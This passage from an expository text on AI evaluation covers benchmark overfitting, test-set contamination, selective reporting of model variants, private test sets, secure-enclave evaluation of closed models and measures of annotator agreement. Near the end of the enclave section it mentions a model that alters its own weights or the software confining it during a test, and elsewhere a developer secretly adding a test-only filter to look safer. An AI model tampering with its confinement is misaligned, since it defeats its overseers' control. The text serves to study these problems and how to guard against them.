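The attack shows what a determined team could achieve, but most teams are trying to solve the task. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for overfitting in about a hundred Kaggle competitions by comparing the scores that teams saw during each contest with scores on fresh data of the same kind. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) and *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) both say the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting. PANDA fits this pattern, since many teams did about as well on the internal set as on the tuning set they had used to guide their work.

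ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, is a harder case because researchers had used the same test images for years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that each improvement on those images came with a larger improvement on newly collected ones. If researchers had been tuning their models to the old images, the improvement on the new ones should have been smaller. This result rules out the most dangerous form of adaptive overfitting, but not every form. Overfitting could also have lowered every model's accuracy on the new images by the same amount. That loss would be hard to distinguish from one caused by harder images, because the new images did not come from exactly the same distribution as the old ones.

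Two things may explain why the damage has been limited. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that competing models often make similar predictions, so a thousand submissions may contain far fewer than a thousand different guesses about the labels. Researchers also tend to publish only when they clearly beat the previous best. Blum and Hardt had already made a similar point, that people who use a test only to check whether a new system is well ahead of the old one are in effect following their rule, the Ladder.

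The Medical Segmentation Decathlon is less reassuring. After the first phase, each team could submit only once, on three new tasks. The rankings before and after this change were similar, which the organisers took as a sign that teams had not overfitted much. They also reported that no team in the top eight had moved by more than two places. This is true of the final top eight, but Lupin fell from fourth after the first phase to tenth. Since the tasks also changed, this fall could reflect overfitting or a method that suited the new tasks less well.

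The Kaggle and ImageNet results mostly concern large test sets. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* puts the usual size of a machine learning test set at ten thousand cases or more. An organiser with 300 expert-labelled replies cannot assume that the same amount of reuse would do as little harm.

### Test questions in the training data

A language model may have learned the answers before anyone submits it. Developers train these models on text from across the web, which may include test questions, their answers or close variants. This is called *contamination*. Withholding the labels does not prevent it if the organiser took the cases from published exams or old forum posts.

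A good way to look for contamination is to compare scores on an old test with scores on a fresh one. Zhang and colleagues (2024), cited in *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026), wrote new school maths problems to match GSM8k, a popular public test. Models from the Phi and Mistral families lost up to 13% of accuracy on the new problems. Such a drop suggests contamination, but the new problems might also have been slightly harder despite the effort to match them.

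An experimenter can remove that doubt by contaminating models on purpose. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed copies of the MATH test, 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, into ordinary web text. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies, from zero copies to 3,162.

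Models that had seen up to about ten copies of the test problems scored close to those that had seen none. At around 100 copies, performance jumped to its ceiling. The researchers then either reworded the problems and kept the numbers, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. Either way, the models they tested, including some that had seen 316 copies, got at most 0.04% of the problems right. The models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics they could use on a variant.

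The first signs of memorisation did not show up in the raw score. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted the text of the official solutions, using a loss that is lower when the prediction is better. By extrapolating from five small uncontaminated models, they estimated that this loss would never fall below 3.594, however much computing was used to train on clean text. Almost all the models that had seen even one copy did better than that. Five small models are weak evidence for a claim about unlimited computing, but the comparison shows that a leak can affect a model well before it affects the score.

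Contamination also showed in how the models answered. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each word. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the score of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of 40, because one wrong word could stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorized solution. Long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones. Further training on fresh text also weakened the memorization, so the effect of a leak depends on what else the model is trained on.

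These thresholds don't apply to commercial models. A hundred copies made up about 2% of the training text for the largest model in the experiment, a much larger share than a stray copy would be among the trillions of words that a large developer uses. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The small models also couldn't solve the problems without memorising them, so rewording the problems made the memorisation obvious. A model that can solve many of the problems and has memorised some of the rest would lose only part of its score, and an organiser would find it harder to tell whether the drop came from the leak or from ordinary difficulty with the new wording.

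### Reporting only the best result

Developers can inflate a score by choosing which results to publish, even if the model has had no prior exposure to the questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Cruz and Aji report that providers tested up to 27 private variants of a model there before making one public, and disclosed only the highest-scoring one.

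Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants of a model on 300 cases with right and wrong answers, then publishes the best score. If each variant is right 85% of the time, luck typically moves its score by about 2 percentage points. The best of 27 independent scores would be about 4 points above the average, so the developer would publish roughly 89%. The gain is smaller in practice because real variants of one model tend to fail on the same cases. Some variants may also be better than others, and a developer has good reason to release those. But the developer can't tell whether the chosen variant was better or just lucky without testing it again on new cases.

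The organiser can prevent this by publishing every result or requiring each developer to commit to one version before scoring, but not by hiding the test questions.

### An index that moved to private tests

A well-known recent attempt to limit contamination comes from Artificial Analysis, which tests language models and combines the results into a single Intelligence Index. When it announced version 4.2 in September 2026, the company said it had added private test sets to prevent gaming (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Tests with private tasks or answers made up 40% of the index before version 4.3, according to a copy of the company's next announcement in the newsletter The Code. Version 5, released in late October, raised this share to 60%, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese technology news report.

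The weights on the company's methodology page match that figure. Artificial Analysis describes the tasks in AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA as private, and its *AI Model Evaluations* labels FrontierCode and AA-Omniscience the same way. An official server grades CritPt.

| Test in version 5 | Type of task | Weight | Private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Yes |
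| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual recall | 15% | Yes |
| CritPt | Research problems in physics | 10% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows in business software | 5% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work on a command line | 15% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Other command-line work | 10% | No |
| HLE-Diamond | Hard academic questions | 10% | No |
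| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | No |

IT之家 also reports that the gap between the leading model and the best open model (one whose weights anyone can download) grew from 3 points under version 4.3 to 12 under version 5. It attributes the wider gap to the private questions, which removed gains that developers had made by optimising for public ones. If so, the older index overstated how capable open models were.

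The change in the gap cannot establish this, because Artificial Analysis changed the tasks as well as their secrecy. Version 5 gives more weight to long practical assignments. FrontierCode now grades whether the software's maintainers would accept a change as well as whether the program passes its tests, and one serious fault reduces the score to zero. A model could do worse on such tasks even if it had never seen an old test question.

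The individual results count against contamination as the main explanation for the gap between open and closed models. IT之家 describes the gap as most glaring on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private. On HLE-Diamond, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%, while Claude Opus 5.5, the overall leader, scored 68%. On FrontierCode, which is private, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. These figures show that a large gap can appear on a test that isn't secret, but not that earlier scores were free of contamination, because new public questions have had little time to leak.

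The 12-point gap also depends on which models count as open. It is the difference between Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 and whose developer had promised to release the weights but had not yet done so. The best models with weights already available scored 32, 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. To measure how much contamination contributed to the gap, Artificial Analysis would need to test the same models on public and private questions of the same type and difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues tried to do for school maths.

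### Checking a test that outsiders cannot see

Private tests make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues found one in a widely used open-source program for scoring language models. The program marked only about 70% of the official MATH solutions correct. They worked with the developers to fix the error. They could do this because the problems, solutions and scoring code were all public.

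Errors in the reference labels can also hide real differences between models. Cruz and Aji describe how Vendrow and colleagues (2025) removed the faults from GSM8k. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original test, but on the cleaned version Llama made eight times as many as Claude. If GSM8k had been secret, readers would probably have kept treating the two models as equals.

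Cruz and Aji propose keeping a test secret only until scoring ends. They model the process on school olympiads, where contestants know the rules and the general syllabus but not the problems. Researchers would contribute tasks through an open call, and contributors could not enter models in the same round. A committee would choose the tasks, check them for ambiguity and for overlap with existing material, and seal them. Developers would commit to a fixed version of their model before any tasks were revealed. The organisers would then run every entry with the same software and publish the scores, tasks and scoring code for others to inspect.

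Participants would not know the types of task in advance, which goes further than most challenges. This suits testing a general-purpose model, but not helping a hospital find the best system for one kind of scan. Because each entry gets one attempt, the sealed exam would prevent adaptive reuse and stop developers from picking the best of many official scores. It would also prevent contamination from the test itself if the contributors wrote new problems rather than adapting old ones.

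The organisers would publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed archive in advance, and anyone could later compare it with the fingerprint of the released archive. A match would prove that nobody had altered the tasks after seeing the results, but not that the answers were right. If the organisers found a scoring error during the event, they would announce it, correct the software and rerun all the entries.

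Releasing a hidden test later lets outsiders check it, but they can find mistakes only after the first ranking is out. By then, a company may have chosen a model or cited the result in support of a safety claim. A released test also can't serve as a hidden test again, so the organisers need new tasks for every round, and a higher score the following year could mean better models or easier tasks. A company that keeps its test private can use the same questions for longer and compare models over time, but readers have to trust its labels.

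Organisers can let outsiders check a hidden test without publishing all of it. Artificial Analysis publishes example tasks from AA-Briefcase, which let outsiders judge the format and some of the grading. Outsiders could learn more from a random sample of the real test. If an organiser released 100 of 1,000 cases and experts found ten wrong labels, they could estimate that about 10% of the labels in the whole test were wrong, give or take 6 percentage points. Those 100 cases would no longer be hidden, but the organiser could keep using the other 900. Independent reviewers could also inspect the full test under a confidentiality agreement before scoring, which would catch some mistakes before anyone relied on the ranking.

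The sealed exam has another problem when a developer will not hand over its model. Cruz and Aji would let such a developer keep the model on its own servers and promise not to change it during the event. The developer would then receive the questions as soon as scoring began. A leak at that point would do limited harm to an exam that the organisers are about to publish, but it could ruin a private test meant to be used for years. In either case, the organisers have only the developer's word that the model answering the questions is the one it entered.

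## Keeping the test questions and the model secret from each other

When a developer keeps its model on its own servers, outsiders have to send the test questions there. They usually test commercial language models this way, through the company's interface. The company's computers handle the questions in readable form, so the test set is no longer hidden from the company, which would gain most from seeing it. An evaluator (here, whoever holds the questions) could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, as the organisers of PANDA and mRALE did with the teams' software. This would require the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Weights are expensive to produce, and anyone with a copy could run the model without the company's permission or its safeguards.

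### Contracts, copies and neutral hosts

One compromise is a contract in which the developer promises not to log the evaluator's questions or train on them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that such arrangements have long kept outside test questions confidential. They were announcing work by Google DeepMind, which is on the developer's side of these contracts. The evaluator cannot check that the developer keeps this promise, and the developer could break it by accident. For example, an engineer might forget to exempt one server from routine logging, and a colleague might add the logs to a training set months later. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, warn that contracts and no-logging systems could both fail to prevent such leaks.

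If the developer hands over the weights instead, the evaluator's questions stay secret, but the weights could leak. This is easy with open models. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading closed model's weights unencrypted to protect a benchmark. Some testers do get direct access to weights for work that requires it, such as reading or altering a model's internal activity, but they tend to have close ties to the developer or even work there.

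Both sides could also send their material to a third party they trust, which would run the test. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, includes this option. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a similar service in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Developers can submit models, and the institute tests them on data hidden from the developers, starting with tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A public agency may be easier to trust than a commercial partner, but a company that will not give its weights to a benchmark organiser may not want to give them to an agency either.

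Hospitals face a version of this problem because they often cannot release patients' scans. MedPerf, a platform from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, lets researchers test medical AI on private data that never leaves the institution holding it. This protects patients' privacy, but a developer may not want to send a readable copy of its model to every hospital. Trask and colleagues report that MedPerf has more recently evaluated encrypted imaging models inside Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service built on secure enclaves.

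### What happens inside an enclave

Suppose the patients' association from the invented challenge wants to use a secure enclave to test a company's closed model on its 300 hidden replies. The two could follow the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, which uses PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. One party rents a suitable machine from a cloud provider and starts the enclave. The chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the provider's staff would find only scrambled data if they inspected it. The party that rented the machine can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
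2. The machine loads its software in layers, from the firmware up to the application. Before each layer starts, the layer below computes its *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. This step is called *measurement*.
3. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprints. It uses a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. The signed report is the *attestation*.
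4. The association and the company each check the attestation for themselves. They verify the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they expect. Each also supplies a random number that the report has to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. Each party sends its material in a form that only this enclave can decrypt. The company sends the weights and the code that runs the model, and the association sends the replies and the scoring code.
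6. Each party reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whichever party they chose beforehand, and shuts down, destroying the memory key.

The check in step 4 is of little use unless the parties know which software a fingerprint belongs to. The best solution is a *reproducible build*, in which anyone can turn the public source code into an exact copy of the program and compute its fingerprint. The association does not have to rebuild the software itself. If several independent groups do so, a single honest one that finds a mismatch can expose a substitution.

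Fingerprints taken at loading also cannot show whether the programs change afterwards. An administrator who could log in later might alter them without changing the signed report. The software inside an enclave therefore has remote login disabled, along with the keyboard, mouse and screen.

Even then, both parties have to trust the chip manufacturer, which holds the keys used to certify each chip and writes the lowest layers of firmware, whose source code is not public. Researchers have also broken into enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that infer secrets from side effects of a computation and others that exploit the way a machine addresses its memory. Because the attestation covers the firmware, a party can refuse a version with a known weakness, but not one whose weakness nobody has reported. Running the test on enclaves from several manufacturers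 would let each reader rely on the result from a manufacturer they trust, but it would also put the secrets at greater risk, since breaking any one enclave could leak them all.

### Why hidden code may use only approved operations

Attestation can show which code is running, but the code may still be harmful. If the company's program copied the 300 replies to an outside server, the enclave would still run it and produce a signed attestation for it.

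When both parties can read all the code, they can check it for such a leak. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short public program that compares two numbers and reports only which is larger, check that the enclave is running it, and send in their balances. Testing a commercial model is harder because the company's code may contain trade secrets, and the evaluator may want to hide how it scores the answers.

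The proposed solution lets each party black out sensitive passages of its code, provided that those passages use only operations from an approved list. A language model's calculations consist largely of simple steps, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers, which open-source libraries supply and which do not send data over a network. When a party submits its code, a tool called syft-restrict checks the blacked-out passages and certifies that they call nothing outside the list. The association still cannot see how the company has arranged the steps, but it can tell that the hidden passages cannot send its replies anywhere.

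The same restriction stops the evaluator's hidden code from sending out the weights, but the results still have to leave the enclave. This matters more when a test examines the model's internal activity, because the evaluator's code then works directly with the weights and could copy them into the results if the results had no length limit. Tinfoil (2026), a company that provides enclaves, describes working on such tests with Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. In the system that Schnabl and colleagues built, only a single combined result leaves the enclave. That leaks little, but it would not be enough for an evaluator who needs to read the model's answers and grade them by hand.

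### Proving which model took the test

The approved list controls where data can go, but it cannot show that the company submitted the model it sells. A company could add a filter built entirely from approved operations just for the test, making its model look safer than the commercial version.

Schnabl and colleagues designed a way to detect whether a developer has swapped models. Their enclave computes fingerprints of the weights, the test code and the questions, signs them together with the result, and publishes the signed record. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave checks the weights against the fingerprint in that record and runs only if they match. The customer receives proof that the answer came from the model with the published score. The organisers of Cruz and Aji's sealed exam could use this method instead of relying on a developer's promise not to swap models,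 if the developer also agreed to serve its customers from enclaves.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran the smallest Llama-3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, on an Amazon enclave that could not use graphics processors. Producing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost \$5.80, compared with \$2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave and \$0.12 on a graphics processor. Doing without a graphics processor therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave roughly doubled it again. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit the available memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test and the uncompressed version scored 58.9%, though the two runs also allowed different lengths of text. An evaluator who has to test a compressed model can prove which full model it came from, but not that the two would get the same score.

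Enclaves that include a graphics processor avoid most of these problems. Trask and colleagues report that these enclaves have a computing overhead of less than 5%, a figure from NVIDIA, which makes the processors.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined first tried the idea across organisations in 2024, with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which put little at risk because it used public material. GPT-2, an old model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, replaced the institute's confidential data. The enclave used an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor on Microsoft's cloud.

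With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so the trial was more a test of reaching agreement than of hardware speed. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that neither side had put in a real secret, so the trial could not show whether a company would trust an enclave with a valuable model.

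In a pilot that Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026, the company and an outside evaluator kept the model and the test questions secret from each other. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. The evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on outside audits of AI companies. AVERI ran the test on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and one Nvidia H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

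AVERI's questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. No model had ever processed them. They covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Suppliers wrote them under strict confidentiality agreements, and MLCommons did not share them widely even with the working groups that had defined the hazards. In a separate run, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

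AVERI encrypted the AILuminate prompts, decrypted the model's outputs, and had its own staff grade them. Trask and colleagues do not say who graded the outputs in the Singapore run. OpenMined reports that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses in either run, and that neither evaluator could see the model's weights.

The partners published no safety scores. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The public therefore learned that two organisations could run such a test, but not how safely the model behaved. MINT Research also reports that AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI's policy is to refuse cash from leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

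### What AVERI had to take on trust

The pilot did not fully meet the conditions for hidden code. To run Gemini using only open-source components, Google would have had to rebuild parts of its software, and the partners judged this too large a task. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of the code or confirm that it used only approved operations. Trask and colleagues report that AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

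Outsiders also could not fully verify the operating system. Google publishes its source code and the expected fingerprints, and its build process has outside validation. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody without those keys can produce an identical copy. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

These gaps matter because, in this pilot, Google both provided the cloud and owned the model, and AVERI wanted to hide the questions from Google. An enclave protects its users from the cloud provider as long as the provider does not collude with the chip manufacturer, which is easier to assume when the provider has no interest in the test. Using another company's cloud would have separated the two roles, as Microsoft's cloud did in the 2024 trial.

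Google is very unlikely to have picked up the test prompts through routine logging, but AVERI could not rule out a deliberate leak through code it had not inspected. The evidence therefore does not fully support the statement by Isaac and colleagues that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The setup still improves on a no-logging contract if the main worry is accidental contamination. It would be less reassuring if a company needed a good result to get permission to sell its model.

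AVERI also had to trust that Google had supplied the right weights. Trask and colleagues do not describe any public record that would let customers check that the model in the enclave was the one they use. The system built by Schnabl and colleagues would allow that check.

The method has not yet been tried on a very large model. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google described as the fastest and cheapest of its family and which had been generally available for more than a year. It fitted on one graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many, often spread across several machines. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to such clusters by encrypting the connections between machines. According to the account of the 2024 trial, clusters create new ways to leak information, since even the timing of messages between processors could reveal something about a model.

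Trask and colleagues expect computing costs to be a smaller obstacle than legal agreements and code review. They hope that checking an enclave will eventually be as simple as looking for the padlock icon in a web browser. They also speculate that enclaves could help contain a dangerous model during a test. If the model altered its own weights or the software confining it, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. The pilot did not test this, and it would work only if the enclave kept measuring its software during the run, because a fingerprint taken at loading does not reflect later changes.

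### Is this "double-blind"?

The partners call the pilot the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of its class, meaning that the developer could not see the questions and the evaluator could not see the weights. In a double-blind clinical trial, by contrast, neither the patients nor their assessors know who received the drug and who received the placebo, so their expectations cannot influence the results.

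AVERI knew whose model it was testing. Its staff had to judge whether each output broke the benchmark's rules, and people who know an answer comes from a partner's model may grade it more leniently, or more harshly to show their independence. There is no evidence that either happened, but the enclave could not have prevented either. "Mutual secrecy", which Trask and colleagues also use, describes the arrangement more accurately.

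An evaluator could also hide from graders which model wrote each answer, without changing the enclave. It would collect answers to the same prompts from several models, remove the models' names, shuffle the answers and give them to graders who took no part in the runs. Some graders might still recognise a model by its style, especially if it always refuses in the same words.

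## How reference labels are made when annotators disagree

Graders can disagree about whether an answer is dangerous even when they do not know which model wrote it. In the invented challenge, the patients' association used the majority label of its three nurses, but a careful organiser would do more.

The association would first write instructions that define a dangerous reply and give borderline examples. The nurses would practise on perhaps 50 replies from outside the test and compare their answers, and the association would rewrite any instruction they had interpreted differently. Each nurse would then label the test replies alone, since annotators who confer can copy each other's mistakes. Once the labelling was finished, the association would measure how well the nurses agreed and settle the disputed replies.

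### Why annotators disagree

Suppose two nurses mark a reply as acceptable and one marks it as dangerous. Someone may have made a mistake, such as overlooking the liver disease the user mentioned earlier. The instructions may be unclear about whether to judge the advice for a typical adult or for this particular user. Or the nurses may have read everything carefully, understood the task the same way and still disagree, say about whether someone with mild chest pain can wait until morning to see a doctor.

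Checking labels again corrects most careless mistakes, and clearer instructions help if the annotators then relabel the affected cases. Neither removes differences of judgement between informed people. Plank (2022) calls such differences "human label variation" in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. She avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all be right.

A two-to-one vote looks the same whatever caused the disagreement, so the organiser has to ask the annotators for more than a label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes VariErr, a data set built this way. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each choice. They then judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. A label was probably a slip if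 the annotator who gave it later rejects it, and is probably a reasonable reading if the others accept it despite having chosen differently.

An annotator's change of mind can also be a sign of doubt. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) report that people who had marked metaphors in texts withdrew some of their markings when they looked again four to eight weeks later. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman consider these hard cases, on which people resolve their doubts differently from day to day.

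Some wrong labels come from records that were not made for testing software. Clifford (2020), in *The Future AI in Healthcare*, notes that hospital staff may record an event hours later and enter the wrong time. An organiser who takes labels from such records cannot correct these errors by giving annotators better instructions.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is *percent agreement*, the share of cases that two annotators label the same way. It can be high by chance if one label is much more common than the other. In both of these invented tables, two annotators agree on 90 of 100 cases.

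| Unsafe cases are rare | B says unsafe | B says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A says safe | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

| Unsafe cases are common | B says unsafe | B says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says unsafe | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| A says safe | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

*Cohen's kappa* is the unweighted form of the chance-corrected measure used in PANDA:

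$$\kappa = \frac{P_A - P_E}{1 - P_E}$$

Here $P_A$ is the observed agreement and $P_E$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator says "unsafe". When each annotator calls 10% of cases unsafe, $P_E$ is $0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 0.82$, so kappa is $0.08/0.18$, or 0.44. When each calls half the cases unsafe, $P_E$ is 0.50 and kappa is $0.40/0.50$, or 0.80.

The lower kappa reflects a real weakness in the labels. When unsafe cases are rare, the annotators agree on only 5 of the 15 cases that at least one of them called unsafe, compared with 45 of 55 when unsafe cases are common. But annotators can get a lower kappa without being less accurate. Two people who are each right on 95% of cases and err independently would get a kappa of 0.81 if half the cases were unsafe and 0.47 if about 6% were. Organisers should therefore be careful when comparing kappas between collections with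 different shares of unsafe cases.

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators. *Fleiss's kappa* extends the idea to more by averaging agreement over all pairs of annotators to get $P_A$ and calculating $P_E$ from everyone's pooled labels. Suppose the three nurses all agree on 850 of the 1,000 replies and split two to one on the other 150. In a split, one of the three pairs agrees, so $P_A$ is $(850 + 150/3)/1000 = 0.90$. If 20% of all the labels are "dangerous", $P_E$ is 0.68 and kappa is 0.69.

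*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels for the same case, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole collection. The organiser chooses how heavily to count each kind of disagreement. For example, if differences on a five-point danger scale are squared, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2. Alpha also works when each annotator has labelled only some of the cases.

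When people outline objects on images, they can agree on most pixels just because most of the image is background. If a tumour covers 1% of a scan, two people who outline non-overlapping areas of that size still agree on 98% of the pixels. Organisers therefore compare the two outlines using the Dice score, with one person's outline in place of the system's, or the *Jaccard index*, which divides the area that both people marked by the area that at least one of them marked. If each person marks 100 pixels and 80 of these overlap, the Dice score is 0.80 and the Jaccard index is 80/120, or 0.67.

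Researchers in computational linguistics have tended to accept a data set if kappa reaches about 0.67. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman show why a fixed threshold is a poor guide. In their model, annotators always agree on easy cases, and on hard cases each annotator in effect tosses a coin. If both labels are equally common, kappa estimates the share of easy cases. With 1,000 cases and a kappa of 0.80, about 800 are easy and 200 are hard. Two annotators will agree by chance on about half of the hard cases, so roughly 100 of their 900 agreed labels are random. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that as many as 125 could plausibly be random.

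A dataset with a lower kappa can have more reliable labels if more people annotated each case. Suppose annotators always label easy cases correctly and toss a coin on hard ones. If five annotators agree unanimously on 660 of 1,000 cases, kappa is likely to be about 0.64, but no more than about 5% of those 660 labels should come from coin tosses, because five coins rarely all land the same way. This model is crude, since real annotators also make mistakes on easy cases and some hard cases are harder than others. It still gives organisers a reason to report the number of unanimous cases as well as the overall kappa.

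### From several labels to one

The usual way to produce a consensus label is a *majority vote*. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, majority voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. But if all three are wrong on the same 10% of cases, the majority is wrong on those cases too, and accuracy stays at 90% (Dorner and Hardt, 2024, *Don't Label Twice*).

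Real annotators probably fall in between, because some cases are harder for everyone. If each nurse is right on 95% of the easier four-fifths of replies and on 70% of the rest, her overall accuracy is still 90%, but the majority is right only about 95% of the time. Voting can even make labels less accurate, since on replies where each nurse has only a 30% chance of noticing the danger, the majority notices it 22% of the time.

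With *expert adjudication*, two annotators label every case and a third person decides the ones they disagree on. If the two annotators are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they disagree on 18% of cases. An equally accurate adjudicator brings accuracy to 97.2%, the same as a three-person vote, but with an average of 2.18 labels per case instead of 3. Even a perfect adjudicator would raise it only to 99%, because nobody reviews the 1% of cases that both annotators get wrong. Mistakes that annotators tend to share also go unreviewed. The adjudicator's habits shape the labels for the most difficult cases, and seeing the earlier answers may sway the decision.

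A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. The *Dawid–Skene model*, published in 1979, estimates each annotator's reliability from the labels alone. The organiser needs a record of who gave which label, and enough labels from each person to estimate their error rates. The calculation starts from the majority labels and estimates how often each annotator says "dangerous" when a reply is dangerous and when it is acceptable. It uses those rates to calculate the probability that each reply is dangerous, re-estimates the rates from the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

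For a single reply, the probability is

$$P(\text{dangerous}) = \frac{p\prod_j a_j}{p\prod_j a_j + (1-p)\prod_j b_j}$$

Here $p$ is the share of dangerous replies in the collection, $a_j$ is the probability that annotator $j$ would have given the label they did if the reply were dangerous, and $b_j$ is the same probability if the reply were acceptable. Suppose one nurse is right 95% of the time, the other two are right 70% of the time, and only the first says "dangerous". The product of the $a_j$ is $0.95 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.0855$, and the product of the $b_j$ is $0.05 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.0245$. If half of all replies are dangerous, the probability that this one is dangerous is 78%, and her label overrides the majority. If only 20% of replies are dangerous, the probability falls to 47% and the majority prevails.

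The basic model assumes that annotators err independently given the true label, and that each annotator is equally reliable on every case of a given type. If two nurses learned the same outdated rule, their agreement will raise their estimated reliability and lower that of a colleague who correctly disagrees.

*STAPLE*, short for simultaneous truth and performance level estimation, applies much the same method to outlines. It takes several people's outlines of the same image, with every pixel marked or unmarked, and estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to the structure. It also estimates each person's sensitivity (the share of the structure that they marked) and specificity (the share of the background that they left unmarked). The analyst then chooses a probability threshold and keeps the pixels above it, so the reference outline depends partly on that choice. *Large scale crowdsourced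 radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* used a threshold of 0.95, while *Automated hippocampal segmentation algorithms evaluated in stroke patients* used 0.999 and added a visual check for errors.

Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski (2013), in *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation*, describe known weaknesses of STAPLE. The original version treats neighbouring pixels as unrelated and each annotator as equally reliable across the whole image, and it can fail when annotators differ greatly in reliability. They compared ways of building the reference on four tasks, including finding landslides in satellite images and blood vessels in medical ones. The ranking of the programs depended heavily on how the reference was built. STAPLE's estimates tended to get worse when there were few annotators or their outlines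 differed greatly. Voting favoured the most obvious features, which made the programs look better than they were.

### The 2013 mitosis-detection challenge

Pathologists count mitoses (dividing cells) to judge how fast a breast tumour is growing. In the 2013 challenge AMIDA13, teams built software to find mitoses on slides from 23 patients, 12 for training and 11 for testing. *Assessment of algorithms for mitosis detection in breast cancer histopathology images* (Veta, van Diest and colleagues, 2014) explains how four pathologists produced the reference labels.

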